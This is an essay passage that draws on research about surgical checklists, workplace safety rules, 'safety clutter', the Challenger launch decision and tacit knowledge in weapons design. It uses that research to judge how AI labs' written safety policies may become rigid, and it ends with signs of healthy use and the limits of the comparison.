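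Part of the difference may be due to the patients. About 61% of the Ontario operations were on people who did not stay in hospital, so there was less harm to prevent. At the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the fall in deaths could have been due to chance, although the fall in complications was clear. The Ontario result is also compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it does not prove that the list was useless.

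Another explanation is that Ontario's staff treated the checklist as paperwork. The province did not require formal team training, and hospitals reported their own compliance, often through a nurse who noted whether the team had completed the list. Urbach and colleagues point out that most other studies that found large benefits had combined a checklist with extensive team training, or had used a much longer list covering the whole hospital stay. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, an audit at one hospital, cites earlier findings that individual team members, particularly senior doctors, often resisted the list and kept colleagues from using it as intended. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had run some kind of educational programme, and because nobody observed operations for the Ontario study, it can't show whether teams discussed the items or just ticked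 them off.

Results from individual hospitals in the 2009 study suggest that a checklist can work both by telling staff what to do and by getting them to talk to each other. At one lower-income hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A plain instruction seems to have been enough there. At one high-income hospital, staff already took all six measured steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, so the new conversations may have helped. However, the study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

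People also tend to perform better when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room did not explain the improvement, but all the hospitals knew they were in a study. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, found mixed results.

The Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance but no measurable benefit. In the earlier study, staff often skipped steps, yet their patients apparently did much better. The two compliance figures measure different things, but a high completion rate is still weak evidence that a safety procedure is working.

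### Rules as limits and rules as expert practice

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013), a review of research since 1986 on workplace safety rules, describes two views of these rules. In the first, experts work out the best way to do a job, and management imposes it on workers, who are prone to error. The rules are fixed limits, and management should suppress violations. In the second, the workers are the experts. Their rules are patterns they have built up through experience, and a skilled worker knows how to adapt them when they don't fit the situation.

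Fixed written rules help novices, and inspectors can check compliance, but organisations usually respond to an exception by adding another rule. Skilled workers who adapt to the situation handle exceptions better, but their methods are hard for outsiders to see and for newcomers to learn. Hale and Borys want organisations to combine the two approaches by constantly monitoring and adapting their rules.

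Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, looked for both classical management and constructivist thinking in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. Twelve of them described 33 situations in which safety, productivity, training and compliance conflicted. Staff had devised their own routines for 22 of these. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks and a lot of paperwork, so they summarised the necessary information on one page, which the rules allowed. Twelve of the routines broke a rule. The researchers judged that three of these slightly increased the safety risk and two reduced it.

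None of the routines had been added to the written rules, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tested them for new risks. In nine cases the squadron hid its solution from the rest of the organisation. The findings show that an organisation can enforce its rules strictly and still not know how people actually work. They can't be used to estimate how common such routines are, because the researchers chose this squadron expecting it to be inventive.

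*Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, distinguishes rules by how much discretion they leave to the people who follow them. A goal, such as driving safely, leaves the method open. A process rule sets out how people should reach a decision, for instance by assessing the risks before starting a new task. An action rule specifies the behaviour itself, such as wearing a hard hat on a building site. Anthropic's original requirement to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute was close to an action rule, while its current requirement to publish Risk Reports is a process rule.

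Action rules are easy to check, and they suit emergencies and work where many people have to predict each other's actions. But they run into more exceptions, and serious accidents tend to lead to more such rules. A company can keep its own rules useful by checking whether each breach resulted from bad conduct or a bad rule, then rewriting or scrapping the bad rules. According to Hale and colleagues, detailed rules from a distant regulator weaken this process because the company can no longer scrap a rule that doesn't fit. They warn that because national rules are hard to change, both the regulations and the companies become rigid.

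The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, commissioned the paper for a debate about reducing the regulatory burden. Its argument nonetheless suggests an advantage of California's SB 53, which lets companies write and revise their own frameworks.

### How useless procedures survive

Drew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, and his colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, reports that Rae's group found that organisations create clutter by duplicating activities, specifying simple tasks in too much detail, and applying rules outside the setting they were meant for. For example, an office worker might have to follow a protocol designed for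 dangerous work in the field.

The talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes a mine where workers had to fill out a card identifying hazards before each job. The managers thought the system was working because they received hundreds of cards a day. Provan and the company went through a month's worth, about 8,000, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had filled out both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken but the job couldn't wait, so the worker did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

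Such procedures survive partly because it is easier to add a safety task than to remove one. Organisations keep adding tasks in response to accidents and outside pressure, but they rarely have occasion to ask which tasks they could drop. Provan adds that people who question a form worry that they will seem not to care about safety, or be blamed if an accident follows. Karnofsky described a similar reaction when he tried to loosen the RSP.

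Outside checks can make the problem worse. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people in Australian construction. One contractor dealt with four or five external auditors a year, each with a different idea of what its safety system should contain. Another interviewee said companies had introduced short risk cards because nobody read the 60-to-90-page safety documents, but had kept the long documents too. AI companies could end up in the same position, because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each ask for their own reports.

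There is less evidence that clutter causes accidents. Provan, who runs a safety consultancy, argues that it makes organisations less safe by using up workers' time and teaching them to distrust every procedure. Raheemy and colleagues find this plausible but say a direct link to serious injuries needs more evidence. Lim and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter, so a company that cuts too much could lose something that was protecting people.

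An ineffective procedure can also reassure people. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe cases in which safety activities gave people confidence that the evidence did not justify. METR had a similar concern about Anthropic's August Risk Report. It doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

### Formal review before the Challenger launch

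A procedure can also fail even when experts take it seriously. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a flaw that its engineers had known about for years. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal had enough margin to withstand it, and accepted the risk.

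More damage appeared on later flights, and each time the engineers analysed it and took the result through NASA's formal reviews before the next launch. The once unexpected fault gradually became a normal finding, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly broke them to meet a schedule.

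On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any previous launch. They had seen the worst gas leakage after the coldest earlier flight, but also some after a warm one, and could not calculate how much the cold would matter. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation to wait. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

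Vaughan thought that NASA's insistence on quantitative evidence had made its reviews rigorous in ordinary cases but left little room for an experienced engineer's unease. This is a serious problem for any policy that replaces tacit judgment with preset tests, because reviewers can dismiss the most important warning if it isn't in the required form.

### Nuclear weapons and skills without practice

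Written records may also fail to preserve a skill once people stop practising it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers to argue that the designers relied heavily on knowledge they had never written down. If design work stopped and nobody passed this knowledge on, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country could build them again, but its scientists would have to rediscover part of what their predecessors knew.

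Nobody has observed such a complete loss, and weapons designers have some interest in believing they are hard to replace. Still, the argument is relevant to automating red-teaming. Anthropic can keep every transcript from its human testers and use Claude to repeat their attacks. If it stopped employing human testers, future staff could see from the records what the testers had tried, but might not learn how to notice that everyone was asking the wrong questions.

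### Signs to look for at an AI lab

These studies suggest what an outside reviewer could look for, besides whether a lab has completed the steps in its policy.

| Source of the comparison | Sign of healthy use | Sign of ossification |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | Staff can name decisions that changed because a required review made them talk | The lab reports full compliance but cannot say what any step changed |
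| Workplace rules | Staff report their workarounds, and the lab tests them and revises the policy | Staff work around the policy and keep quiet about it |
| Safety clutter | The lab drops checks that add nothing and explains why | Each incident or new law adds a document, and none ever goes |
| Challenger | Reviewers compare a new result with the original limit and listen to doubts that nobody can quantify | Reviewers ask only whether a result is worse than the last one they accepted |
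| Nuclear weapons design | Experienced people still practise the work and train newcomers | Only transcripts and automated tools remain |

There are some public signs that written safety rules are being used well. Karnofsky says the ASL-3 safeguards report changed how staff discussed exemptions. Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use is a less clear example, because it stayed out of the RSP, much as the Dutch squadron's routines stayed out of its rulebook.

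Other signs are ambiguous. When Anthropic stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks had found nothing new, it did what the research on clutter recommends. But even a working check for a rare danger will find nothing most of the time. The lab could test this by planting some bad data and seeing whether the check catches it.

Changes to a threshold are also hard to interpret. A lab that redefines a threshold may be updating a rule that no longer fits, or it may be getting used to something it once considered intolerable. Vaughan's account suggests asking whether the lab would have accepted the present situation when it set the original limit. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could find every change reasonable and miss how far the lab has moved.

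### Limits of the comparison

Surgical teams perform similar operations thousands of times, and hospitals can see which patients do badly. AI labs release a few models a year, and each may be able to do things the previous one could not. *The fog of work*, a study of healthcare, construction and logistics by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, found that organisations relied more on rules from above in controlled settings and more on expert workers' own practices in changing ones. By that standard, detailed rules are poorly suited to a frontier lab.

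Labs also revise their policies within months, which gives a rule less time to become rigid than one in a hospital or a government code, but also leaves less time to find out whether it works. Anthropic abandoned its first preset tests after about a year, having launched only a few models in that time. Even with more than 200,000 operations to compare, Urbach and colleagues could not rule out a modest effect on deaths.

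Surgeons could check whether giving antibiotics on time was followed by fewer infections. AI labs can't make a similar check for the most severe harms that frontier policies address, because those harms have not happened. A lab can measure intermediate results, such as how long it takes to break through a safeguard, but it has to assume that these are related to the chance of a catastrophe.

The shuttle programme is a closer match to AI labs. It had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and every crew had come home. NASA had no earlier disaster of this kind to learn from, and each safe return made the damaged seals look more acceptable. An AI lab whose models have never caused a catastrophe could read its record the same way. But Vaughan's shuttle study is also the hardest to generalise from, because it explains a single decision whose outcome she already knew.
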